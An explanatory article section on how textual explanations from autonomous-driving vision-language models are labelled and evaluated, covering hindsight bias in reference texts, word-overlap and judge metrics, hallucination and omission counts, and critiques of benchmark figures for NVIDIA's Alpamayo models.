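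These annotators were explaining a stranger's driving from video. Kim and colleagues call the texts post-hoc rationalisations, though they argue that visible evidence, such as a turn sign, reflects the typical causes of what drivers do. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) also objects that many of the clips are uneventful, such as cruising on a highway at constant speed, and that some show the driver breaking the rules, for instance by not stopping at a stop sign. In those cases, the annotator has to give a sensible reason for a bad manoeuvre.

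Wayve created a dataset of about 420,000 question-and-answer pairs on 28,000 four-second clips, described in *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). For most of the clips, driving operators labelled events such as braking or changing lanes with short notes, like "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". Wayve added the car's speed, its steering and the output of perception software, and GPT-3.5 turned the notes and data into questions and answers. The other clips came from three half-hour drives, which annotators captioned second by second. GPT-4 used the captions to write about 43 question-and-answer pairs per clip.

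The operators' notes are closer to the driving than the guesses in BDD-X, but "should stop" describes good driving as much as the cause of the car's action. The language model worked from the notes and data, so if a note left out the vehicle ahead, the model's answer could only omit the vehicle or contain something invented.

Rules can also generate references from scene annotations. If a dataset already marks the position of every pedestrian and crosswalk, a program can fill in the template "Is there a pedestrian on the crosswalk?" and calculate the answer. NuScenes-QA, with 460,000 question-answer pairs, builds on such object annotations, and Marcu and colleagues note that its answers average one word. "Why" questions need an additional rule, perhaps one that gives a pedestrian within 20 metres as the reason whenever the car slows. The resulting explanations would all follow the programmer's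 theory of driving, whether or not it fits a particular drive.

The newest approach is to show a large model the scene and the path the driver took, and ask it for the reason. GPT-4.1 was given the expert's path when it wrote the texts for DriveMind, and NVIDIA has used models such as GPT-5 to label driving data for Alpamayo. This is cheap and produces fluent texts, but they are likely to be rationalisations, because the model starts from a known action and searches the scene for something that fits it.

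None of these methods uses the network that will be trained on the texts, so at best the reference explanations record why human drivers acted as they did.

### The hindsight problem

A writer who has seen what happened next can cite a reason that was not visible when the driver made the decision. Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian at the crosswalk:

- At 0 seconds, the vehicle ahead brakes and the driver begins to slow.
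- At 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian steps out from behind the van.
- At 4 seconds, the car stops in front of the crosswalk and she walks past.

An annotator who watches the whole clip will probably write "slowing for a pedestrian on the crosswalk". This reference names the wrong cause, because the driver could not have seen the pedestrian when the slowing began. Training on it also teaches a model to hallucinate. The model receives images only up to 0 seconds, and the pedestrian is not in them, so to reproduce the sentence it has to learn to mention pedestrians when it sees a crosswalk and a slowing car.

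Hindsight can also mislead when everything is visible in time. If the pedestrian and the brake lights are both in view at 0 seconds, the writer has to choose between them, and the car's later path will influence the choice. That path can be useful. If the car waits for the pedestrian to cross after the vehicle ahead has driven off, that is some evidence that the driver cared about the pedestrian. But it is evidence about the final stop, and the driver may have first braked for the vehicle ahead.

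Annotators of BDD-X could stop the video and move backward and forward through it, so nothing protected them from this mistake. Live commentary offers some protection because the driver speaks before knowing the outcome. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduced the SAX dataset, which contains commentary that drivers recorded in real time on London roads. It has only 9.5 hours of driving, compared with BDD-X's 77, and a vocabulary of 34 words. Drivers also have limited time to talk when something is happening, which is when their reasons matter most.

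### How NVIDIA tries to keep the future out

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for showing labellers the entire video. It calls the result "causal confusion", although this is a different problem from a network mistaking a correlation for a cause. Its labelling procedure for human annotators works as follows:

1. Rules select clips that contain an explicit driving decision. There are 16 scenario types, from stopping for a traffic light to preparing for a lane change.
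2. Each clip gets a keyframe, the moment that separates past from future. For a car yielding to a pedestrian or cyclist, it is half a second before the car begins to slow or move aside.
3. The annotator looks at the two seconds before the keyframe and lists the components that might matter, such as a pedestrian on the crosswalk, a red light or a narrowing lane.
4. The annotator then looks at all eight seconds, including the six after the keyframe. They discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise they choose the first decision after the keyframe from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about sideways movement, with at most one of each.
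5. The annotator writes the explanation, using only components from the list made in step 3, plus route or traffic-rule information where it applies.
6. A second annotator checks the result, and experienced auditors check another 10 to 20% of the labels.

In the van example, the keyframe falls before the pedestrian appears. She is not on the list, so the annotator cannot cite her and has to name the braking vehicle. If nothing on the list explains the decision, the annotator must mark the cause as unobserved and briefly say why. This is better than letting annotators search the whole clip for a reason. Discarding unsafe drives also addresses one of the complaints about BDD-X.

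The procedure does less to prevent the subtler kind of hindsight, in which annotators use their knowledge of where the car went to choose among the listed components. Under one checking rule, they should prefer the most immediate cause, such as a stopped vehicle ahead over a red light further on. This convention makes the labels consistent, but if the vehicle ahead and the pedestrian are both visible, annotators following it may well write the same sentence whichever one the driver was reacting to. The two-second window also excludes older causes, such as a warning sign the driver passed five seconds earlier.

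Humans verified about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, a program classifies the car's motion ten times per second into actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and treats a change of action as the decision moment. A large model then receives the video at two frames per second, along with the car's trajectory and the list of actions. Its instructions are to take causes from the first two seconds and use the next six to work out what the car decided. It ranks the possible causes and keeps those that directly influenced the decision. Because the model also sees what the car did, keeping later events out of the automatic labels' causes depends largely on the model following the prompt.

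*Alpamayo-R1* reports that structured labels raised a score for cause-and-effect relationships by 132.8% compared with free-form text. GPT-5 scored 2,000 samples. To reduce hallucination by the judge, NVIDIA split the evaluation into true-or-false questions about the decision, the presence of the causal factors and the validity of the link between them. GPT-5's verdicts matched human ones 92% of the time. But the human evaluators had no direct access to the driver's reasoning either, so this agreement doesn't show whether they or GPT-5 had correctly identified why the driver acted.

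### When the model writes the next model's labels

Alpamayo 2 Super can do the labelling itself. NVIDIA compared its labels with expert annotations on 8,000 internal clips and reports a similarity of 0.652, against 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose VLM of comparable size. An internal judge model assigned the scores. NVIDIA hasn't published how to interpret the scale, so 0.652 can't be read as 65% of the labels being correct. NVIDIA's post also gives the same two numbers for a different test, on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison suggests that driving-specific training helped, but outsiders can't check it.

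By default, the labeller takes the car's future trajectory as input. If a recording doesn't include one, NVIDIA's example code has the model predict a trajectory, then passes it to the labeller as though it were the observed motion. At the crosswalk, a model that fails to detect the pedestrian might predict that the car will carry on, then label the scene with a reason for carrying on, and the label and trajectory would agree because both came from the same mistake.

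These labels are meant for training. According to NVIDIA, automatic labelling turns raw clips into richer training data and cuts annotation "from months to days". The model's download page, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists its training data as about 115,000 hours of driving video with roughly 3.7 million reasoning texts, including synthetic ones. The company has also released an open-source labelling pipeline that needs no human annotators, according to Techedt's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development*.

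*Alpamayo-R1* defends imperfect labels on the grounds that perfect agreement may not be a well-defined target, and that training on many such labels improves a model's performance across varied scenes. That is reasonable if the errors are random, since they will mostly average out over millions of texts, but systematic errors won't. If the labeller names the pedestrian whenever one is visible, a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same, even in scenes where the brake lights were the cause. It will then pass on this bias when it is used as a labeller. A test set with labels from the same source would score the biased explanations as correct, so developers need independently produced references to detect the problem. Even expert annotations are only partly independent, because experts may share the preference for pedestrians.

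### Scoring by shared words

The oldest automatic scores count how many words a model's text shares with the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, does this for sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, it calculates

pₙ = (n-word sequences in the answer that also occur in the reference) / (all n-word sequences in the answer)

and BLEU-4 combines the four fractions:

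BLEU-4 = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference, and equals 1 if the lengths match.

For the reference "The car is slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crosswalk," one model answers, "The car is slowing down because a cyclist is on the crosswalk," but there is no cyclist. Another answers, "Pedestrian crossing, so braking," which is true.

| Answer | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU-4 |
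|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and false | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.73 |
| Terse and true | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0 |

The false answer matches every word of the reference except "pedestrian". The true answer matches only "pedestrian", and gets zero.

CIDEr, a score from image captioning, partly corrects for this by giving less weight to words that are common across the whole dataset, so "the" counts for almost nothing and "pedestrian" counts for more. But CIDEr also averages over sequences of one to four words, and the terse answer shares only single words with the reference, so it still gets zero for three of the four lengths. In an example from Marcu and colleagues, the reference was that the traffic lights were showing green, the model answered that they were showing red, and the answer scored 329. When the reference was "None" and the model answered that no cars were driving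 in its direction, the score was 0.11.

Kim and colleagues used CIDEr to measure how closely their annotators agreed. When two annotators had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97 against each other, compared with 28 for random pairs. In the 165 cases where the two had described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201. When Kim and colleagues replaced one of those reasons with one from a different video that had the same action description, the score was still 137. Someone who had never watched the video could therefore reach about two-thirds of the annotators' score just by knowing what people tend to write about a car that slows down.

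Models have learned what people tend to write. *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports CIDEr scores on BDD-X reasons of 102.6 for ADAPT, 102.7 for DriveGPT4 and 109.1 for its own model. These are all slightly higher than the score of 97 between two annotators, but the comparison is rough because the clips differ.

RAG-Driver shows one way to raise such a score. It searches a database for two similar drives and gives the model their human-written explanations as examples. Yuan and colleagues trained the search to treat drives as similar if their explanations used similar words, giving rare words more weight, much as CIDEr does. This search brought the model's stated reasons much closer to the references, raising their score from 58.9 to 109.1. The model's error in predicting the car's course fell from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees, but its error in predicting speed stayed about the same,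 at 0.69 metres per second compared with 0.67.

The scores fall steeply on unfamiliar material. On 58 question-and-answer pairs from London drives narrated by a professional driving instructor, RAG-Driver's CIDEr for reasons was 17.1 and ADAPT's was 8.6. CIDEr measures word overlap, so it can't show whether the models understood London streets less well or the instructor phrased things differently from American annotators.

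### Scoring with a judge

A language model can grade answers by meaning rather than wording. Marcu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 0 to 5, giving it the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, but no images. GPT-4 handled paraphrases well but sometimes scored answers too highly. In one case, it credited an answer with correctly stating a traffic light's colour when the colour was wrong. It was also slow, taking 13 to 50 minutes to grade the 500-question evaluation set.

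They therefore trained a smaller judge, Lingo-Judge. It receives the question, a human answer and the model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, and the judge keeps the higher result:

S = max over j of F(question, referenceⱼ, answer)

Marcu and colleagues trained the scoring model on early models' answers, which people had marked as right or wrong, then added corrections where it made mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 95% of held-out examples and scored the whole evaluation set in about ten seconds.

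To validate it, they collected human ratings of answers from 15 models and two groups of people, and checked how closely each automatic score followed the human ratings. A Pearson correlation measures how well the scores and ratings fit a straight line when plotted against each other, and a Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings match. A value of 1 is perfect for both.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
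|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| GPT-4 | 0.988 | 0.941 |
| CIDEr | 0.878 | 0.853 |
| BLEU | 0.881 | 0.835 |

BLEU and CIDEr do better here than the red traffic light example would suggest. The correlations compare average scores for whole systems, and over hundreds of answers, better models tend to share more words with the references. Word overlap is therefore good enough to rank systems roughly, but it can't be used to decide whether a single explanation is true.

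Even the averages can go wrong, as some results from the same benchmark show:

| Who answered | Human rating | Lingo-Judge | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, five frames | 93.3 | 96.6 | 81.0 | 361.8 |
| People, one frame | not given | 81.8 | 10.6 | 64.5 |
| Wayve's model, five frames | 57.1 | 60.8 | 15.0 | 65.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, no images | not given | 38.8 | 10.1 | 51.0 |
| FUYU, one frame | 17.7 | 45.4 | 1.9 | 12.0 |

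Wayve's model scores higher than people who saw a single frame on both BLEU and CIDEr, while the people score 21 points higher on Lingo-Judge. The Lingo-Judge result looks much more sensible, but the metric also gives 45.4 to FUYU, a general-purpose VLM that writes long answers, when human raters gave it 17.7. Marcu and colleagues found that Lingo-Judge works best on short answers in the style of their annotators, and they do not expect it to generalise well to new questions. Later work on the DriveBench benchmark found further weaknesses in automatic scores for driving answers.

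Lingo-Judge also doesn't receive the images, so it depends entirely on the reference. For a question about whether any vehicle was stopped at the zebra crossing, the human answer was that there was no crossing. A model answered that no vehicles were stopped at it, which implies that the crossing exists, yet Lingo-Judge gave this answer a 93% chance of being correct. Vicuna-7B, a language model that Marcu and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset without images, gave answers that Lingo-Judge accepted for 38.8% of questions. Some of a model's score therefore comes from learning which answers are common.

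Scores on LingoQA have risen a good deal since then. NVIDIA reports 79.2 for Alpamayo 2 Super, the highest of the 37 models it compared and not far below the score of people shown a single frame.

### What a high score leaves open

Better judges solve the problem of the false cyclist but don't help with the wrong cause. Suppose a driving network slows because of the brake lights ahead, but the reference mentions a pedestrian in the same scene. A perfect judge will accept "Pedestrian crossing, so braking" and may reject a text that accurately reports the brake lights. BLEU, CIDEr and Lingo-Judge all score an answer against a reference, without using anything from the network's computation. A high score therefore shows that the text resembles the reason a person would give for the manoeuvre.

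Kim and colleagues faced this limit with their introspective explanations. The version with weakly aligned attention reached a CIDEr score of 69.5 for reasons, against 62.0 for the rationalisation model. They called this a good sign and described the gain as one of plausibility from a human perspective. That is accurate, because they scored both models against rationalisations by people who had never seen the controller.

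A more recent example is NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, which compares a model's text with reference labels on recorded scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 wrote reasons closer to the references, but it did not compute Alpamayo's trajectories and had no access to what caused them.

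## Checking the explanation against the scene

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the scene itself instead of a reference text. This check exposes hallucinations, but it can't detect when an explanation gives the wrong cause for the car's decision. It is also hard to do fairly, because someone has to decide which things in the scene the explanation should have mentioned, and that decision can change the result a great deal.

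### Kinds of error

The simplest hallucination is an invented object. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a model that answered a question about a road scene as if there were a construction zone, though the images showed none.

Other explanations leave out something important. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene with a red light and a cyclist ahead of the car, with simulated water splashes on the camera lenses. DriveLM-Agent, a baseline model for the DriveLM dataset, listed four cars but neither the light nor the cyclist. An omission isn't strictly a hallucination, because the text contains no unsupported claim, but it becomes one when the model also writes that there is nothing to mention. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) gives an example. With clean images, NVIDIA's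 Alpamayo R1 wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise added, it wrote that it would keep its lane "since no critical agent needs attention".

A text can also identify the right object but get one of its attributes wrong, like the LingoQA answer that called a green traffic light red. Designers of multiple-choice tests use such errors as wrong options. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a wrong option may change a vehicle's colour from black to white, or turn two parked cars into five. *AutoDrive-QA* (2025) tested GPT-4V and Qwen2-VL-72B and found that misidentifications, such as mistaking one traffic sign for another, made up 45.74% of perception errors, although the wrong options partly determine which errors a model can make.

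Errors about position and motion are harder to spot in a still image. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o which way a pedestrian was moving, it answered that she was turning left, apparently because of where she was in the picture.

These kinds of error overlap, so counts of them can differ. In another of Xie and colleagues' scenes, a black pickup truck and a black SUV are behind the car, but DriveLM-Agent reported two white sedans there. One person might count two vehicles with the wrong colour and type, while another might count two invented vehicles and two omitted ones.

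### Questions that assume something false

The fifth kind of error comes from questions with a false premise. In 2023, Atakishiyev and colleagues imagined a passenger asking why the car is turning right when it is turning left. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tried such questions on LLaVA, an open VLM. They chose five scenes from real driving videos and, for each, asked one question that fitted the car's action and one that did not.

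In one scene, the car goes straight through an intersection on a green light, and a sign forbids right turns. When asked a misleading question about a right turn, LLaVA answered incorrectly instead of correcting the question. A good answer would have been that the car is going straight and may not turn right there. LLaVA did no better on the misleading questions in the other four scenes, though its answers to the ordinary questions seemed reasonable.

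Twenty people then judged the answers. On the misleading questions, 97 of their 100 judgements were "incorrect" and three were "not sure". Their judgements were more divided on the ordinary questions, with 78 "correct", nine "incorrect" and 13 "not sure". Seventeen of the 20 said that incorrect responses would affect how safe they felt.

The trial is small, and its questionnaire told participants what the car was actually doing, which a passenger might not know. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention passengers with impaired vision, who may ask a mistaken question in good faith and can't check the answer by looking out of the window.

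A model's answer can also partly accept a false premise in the question. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) includes a night scene with a question about whether a bicycle is overtaking on the right and, if so, what the car should do. LLaVA answered that it could not clearly confirm a bicycle but that there might be "a two-wheeled object on the right", and recommended slowing slightly and leaving extra margin. The caution is sensible at night, but the two-wheeled object probably came from the question.

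*PVFH-Bench* (2026), which uses general images rather than driving scenes, builds its questions from pairs of objects, one present in the image and one absent. A driving version might be, "Is the cyclist to the left or to the right of the pedestrian?" when there is no cyclist. An answer is correct if it says that the cyclist is not there or declines the comparison for that reason. A bare yes or no is wrong, and so is "to the left". The language model that grades the answers doesn't need the image, because the designers already know which object is absent. LLaVA's reply about the bicycle is neither clearly correct nor clearly wrong under this rule.

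### Taking the images away

Questions with false premises show that wording can outweigh the images. To find out how much the images contribute to ordinary answers, Xie and colleagues built the DriveBench benchmark and tested 12 VLMs on it in 17 settings. They started with 200 moments from DriveLM's training data, each with images from six cameras. One setting uses these 1,200 images unchanged. Fifteen others degrade them by simulating problems such as fog, darkness, motion blur, dead cameras and compression errors, which brings the total to 19,200 images. In the last setting, every image is black, so the model has only the question's text.

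The benchmark has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs, but they cover only 200 moments. Of the pairs, 1,261 are basic questions and 19,237 are about damaged images. The categories in the second group add up to 19,273, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.

The questions cover perception (how is this object moving?), prediction (what will it do?), planning (what should the car do?) and behaviour (how will the car itself steer and change speed?). The models had to explain their answers, and GPT-3.5 scored each response from 0 to 100 using detailed instructions. For a multiple-choice perception question, the right option earned 50 points and the explanation up to 50 more. Each cell below gives the score with clean images, the average with damaged images, and the score with no images, rounded to whole numbers.

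| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 22 / 18 / 15 | 29 / 32 / 32 | 14 / 14 / 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 37 / 38 / 24 | 34 / 35 / 39 | 33 / 32 / 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 / 20 / 14 | 35 / 36 / 28 | 45 / 44 / 28 | 48 / 39 / 12 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32 / 33 / 34 | 46 / 38 / 49 | 53 / 55 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 20 |
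| Phi-3 | 23 / 24 / 28 | 40 / 37 / 23 | 60 / 61 / 47 | 45 / 45 / 28 |
| Phi-3.5 | 28 / 28 / 28 | 45 / 38 / 5 | 32 / 28 / 46 | 38 / 49 / 39 |
| Oryx 7B | 17 / 16 / 18 | 48 / 47 / 13 | 54 / 56 / 48 | 34 / 34 / 24 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29 / 28 / 35 | 38 / 40 / 38 | 57 / 55 / 42 | 49 / 48 / 54 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
| DriveLM | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
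| Dolphins | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

Damage to the images made little difference to most models. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with no images than with clean ones. Dolphins, one of the two models fine-tuned for driving, did so on all four tasks.

Part of this could come from the judge, which also gives points for a well-written explanation. Accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions removes that possibility:

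| | Clean images | No images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o got 118 questions right with the images and 119 when they were replaced with black ones. A black image contains no information about how a car is moving, so those 119 correct answers must have come from the question or the model's training. If the model had relied on the images, its accuracy would have fallen towards chance without them. The similar scores therefore don't show that the model is robust to poor visibility.

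This result covers only the overall score, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored every image. The model may have used the images for some questions and lost as many points by misreading them as it gained. Although a small drop counts against grounding, a large one doesn't establish it. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B fell well below the 33% expected from random choice among three options, which suggests that they often declined to choose, the right response when the images are black.

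Xie and colleagues also tested people, who got 93.3% of the perception questions right on clean images and did much worse on damaged ones. These figures are rough, because participants saw only 15 of the 200 moments. According to the longer version of the paper, the researchers favoured cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, so that a single image would contain enough information. Questions that GPT-4o guessed correctly would also pass this filter, which may have made the benchmark easier to answer without seeing the images. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of current ones.

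Worse, a model can justify its answer by referring to a scene it hasn't been shown. In one example, Qwen2-VL 72B received a black image and answered that an object was going ahead because there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". With the real image, it gave the same answer and described a car in the lane ahead. GPT-3.5 gave each answer 75 points, including 10 out of 15 for awareness of environmental conditions.

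### Where the guesses come from

The wording of the questions supplies much of the missing information. DriveBench identifies an object by its camera and its position in the image, for example "the object at (480, 520)" in the front view. An object near the middle of the front view is probably a vehicle travelling in the same direction, so "going ahead" is a good guess. Xie and colleagues plotted the answers that Qwen2-VL 7B gave without images and found that the answers varied with the camera and coordinates in the question. *Robust Driving QA* also reports a model that answered from language patterns without using the image carefully.

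Unbalanced training data also encourage models to ignore the images. In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the multiple-choice answers about the car's own future movement are "going ahead", so a model that always gives this answer is right that often. If it can predict the movement from the images with only 75% accuracy, training will favour ignoring them. BDD-X has a similar imbalance, because most of its actions are stopping or going ahead.

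The researchers made DriveBench more balanced, but a model can still do well by always giving the same answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to the perception questions whatever the images showed, and got exactly half of them right. The best score in the accuracy table is 60%, only 20 more correct answers than a model can get without using the images.

LLaVA-1.5 could often tell how an image was damaged, though. When Xie and colleagues asked the 13B version to identify the damage, it was right for 79.75% of the motion-blur questions and 61.6% of the weather questions. Yet this information had no visible effect on its answers about traffic. Other models usually answered as if the image were undamaged, but gave more cautious answers when the question mentioned the damage. With that reminder, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points in fog and by 14.3 for compressed video, and some models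 replied that they could not determine how the object was moving.

A model is more likely to guess when its visual input is coarse, because it has fewer details that could contradict the guess. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Alpamayo R1 encodes images at 164,000 to 197,000 pixels. In an image 580 pixels wide and 340 high, from a camera that covers 120 degrees, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres ahead would be about nine pixels high and three wide. A camera with a narrower view would show the pedestrian larger, but the colour of a distant traffic light or the direction someone is facing can still be lost.

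Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when heavy noise weakens the visual information, the text generator defaults to phrases that were common in its training data. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their observation that Alpamayo's statements that the lane ahead was clear were just as confident for damaged images as for clean ones.

### Counting errors in five scenes

Hallucination and omission rates depend on what goes in the denominator. Suppose a model writes explanations for five scenes, and an annotator has already listed the objects that matter in each:

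| Scene | Objects that matter | Objects in the text | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian, vehicle ahead | Vehicle ahead | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Red light, vehicle ahead, cyclist | Red light, vehicle ahead | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Pedestrian, vehicle ahead | Pedestrian, vehicle ahead, traffic cones | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Parked truck | Parked truck | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Pedestrian, stop sign | Traffic light | 1 | 2 |
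| Total | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The text mentions eight objects, of which two do not exist, so

hallucination rate = 2 / 8 = 25%

The annotator listed ten objects, of which four are missing from the text, so

omission rate = 4 / 10 = 40%

Counting scenes instead of objects gives different results. Two of the five scenes contain a hallucination (40%) and three contain an omission (60%). *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) instead divides the number of hallucinations in each image by the number of objects in the scene, the text or both. This gives 1/3 for scenes 3 and 5 and zero for the others, for an average of 13.3%.

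The same five explanations therefore have a hallucination rate of 13.3%, 25% or 40%, depending on what is counted. The rate of missed pedestrians varies in the same way. The model missed a pedestrian in two of the five scenes, or 40%, but only three scenes had a pedestrian, so the rate among those is 67%. Published rates, including those in *VLADriveBench* (2026) for ORION and Alpamayo, can be compared only if they are calculated the same way.

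### Alpamayo's text and the labelled scene

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, made such a count for a VLA. They ran Alpamayo-R1-10B, the public version of NVIDIA's 2025 model, three times on each of 100 recorded clips, using different random seeds, which gave 300 outputs. They report 42.5% overall fidelity, 94 missed pedestrians, 48.3% mean consistency between text and action, 37.9% of stated stops not carried out, and "97.7% trajectory fragility". The definitions behind these alarming numbers leave room for much milder interpretations.

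To find out what each text claimed, Mayumu and colleagues searched it for keywords in ten categories of object and ten of action. They compared the objects with automatic labels for cars, people, trailers and trams, recorded within half a second of the prediction. For the 282 outputs with labelled obstacles, they calculated

entity fidelity = (objects in both the text and the scene) / (objects in the text, plus relevant objects missing from it)

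The score for whether the text matched the scene averaged 35.3%. A separate score, action fidelity, measured whether the trajectory matched the action stated in the text, and averaged 49.6%. The 42.5% figure is the mean of these two scores. The paper's abstract describes it as the text matching the scene less than half the time, but action fidelity, which makes up half of the figure, doesn't compare the text with the scene.

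The scene half is low mainly because of omissions. The researchers found only 25 hallucinations, a rate of 8.9%. Many omissions are probably intentional. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that NVIDIA's training texts include only the factors that motivate the driving decision. Suppose the car is following another vehicle, with a pedestrian on the pavement, a car in the next lane and another car crossing behind. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" could be a complete and correct explanation, but it would score 25% because it mentions only one of the four relevant objects.

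The rules for relevance are broad. A pedestrian counts if she is within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side, even if she is walking away from the road. A lead vehicle is any vehicle in front and within 4 metres to the left or right, with no stated limit on how far ahead it can be. Claims about a lead vehicle are therefore easy to confirm, and 98.1% of them passed. The labels include no traffic lights, and the paper doesn't explain how texts about red lights were scored.

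#### The 94 missed pedestrians

The results table lists omissions in "94 scenes (33.3%)", but 94 is 33.3% of the 282 outputs, and there were only 100 clips. With three outputs per clip, the omissions could come from as few as 32 clips. The abstract describes the share as one-third of "pedestrian-relevant scenes", which doesn't match either, because the 282 outputs include those with labelled obstacles of any kind. Without knowing how many outputs had a pedestrian nearby, nobody can calculate how often the model omitted one.

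"Missed" also means only that the text contains no word for a pedestrian. The trajectory may still have left the pedestrian enough room. Some of these omissions may well be dangerous, but finding them would require checking whether the pedestrian was in or near the car's path and whether the plan allowed for her.

Outputs with a fidelity of at least 50% had an average trajectory error of 1.694 metres, compared with 2.278 metres for the rest. Mayumu and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as a predictor of safety. However, a crowded scene contains more objects to omit and is also harder to drive through, so scene difficulty could explain both the low fidelity and the larger errors.

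#### Stops that the car did not make

Comparing the text with the trajectory requires no scene labels. The trajectory always matched the text when the text mentioned keeping the lane or nudging sideways, but it matched only 69.0% of stated decelerations and 62.1% of stated stops. The researchers found 78 mismatches, and in 50 of them the car continued after the text had stated that it would slow or stop.

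A stop counted only if the car's speed at the end of the trajectory was below 0.5 m/s. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it is still moving at 2.2 m/s when the plan ends. The test would count this as a mismatch, although the car is stopping as the text stated. It would also fail a car that stops for a pedestrian and sets off again before the plan ends. In some of the mismatches the car may really drive on despite a stated stop, which is a serious fault, but the 37.9% figure doesn't separate these cases from slow or brief stops. The paper also doesn't give the number of stated stops.

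The mean consistency of 48.3% is harder to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues report low consistency in 53.3% of outputs, which would be 160 of 300, but list only 78 mismatches. Texts without a recognisable action may have scored zero, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 78 mismatches, or at most 26% of outputs, are therefore the safer figure to use.

The model version also matters. If Mayumu and colleagues used the same release as Manalu and colleagues, their model lacked the later training stage that rewards the model for writing text that matches the trajectory.

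#### What 97.7% fragility means

For the last test, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered 10% of their area with a rectangle. They then checked whether the text and the trajectory had changed in 265 valid outputs:

| What changed | Outputs | Share | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory | 221 | 83.4% | Faithful |
| Trajectory only | 38 | 14.3% | Silent failure |
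| Text only | 5 | 1.9% | Reason-only shift |
| Neither | 1 | 0.4% | Robust |

The trajectory changed in 259 of the 265 outputs, or 97.7%. The 221 outputs in the first row count as evidence of fragility in this figure and as evidence of faithfulness in the table, but they don't firmly support either conclusion. Text and trajectory can change together because both depend on the images, even if neither affects the other. A change is also not always a fault, since one would expect a different plan if the rectangle hides the pedestrian.

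The biggest problem is that the paper reports no matching run on undamaged images for this test, so it is unclear how much of the 97.7% comes from the damage. The paper's definition requires the trajectory to move by more than a threshold, but it gives no value for that threshold. Alpamayo's action expert also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same clean images can produce slightly different trajectories. The text varies between runs too. In the baseline runs, where only the seed changed, 88 of the 100 clips produced more than one explanation. After the blur and the rectangle were added, the text changed in 226 of 265 outputs, or 85.3%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the baseline had three runs per clip, but the baseline shows how often the text can change without any damage to the images.

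Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, avoided this problem in their study of the same model. They reset the random seed before each run, so any difference had to come from the images. Across 1,996 scenarios, light fog changed the text in 16.9% of cases, mild noise in 18.1% and the heaviest noise in 52.7%, where even one different word counted as a change. The average error against the recorded drive was 2.00 metres on clean images and rose by 0.01 to 0.30 metres with fog or noise added.

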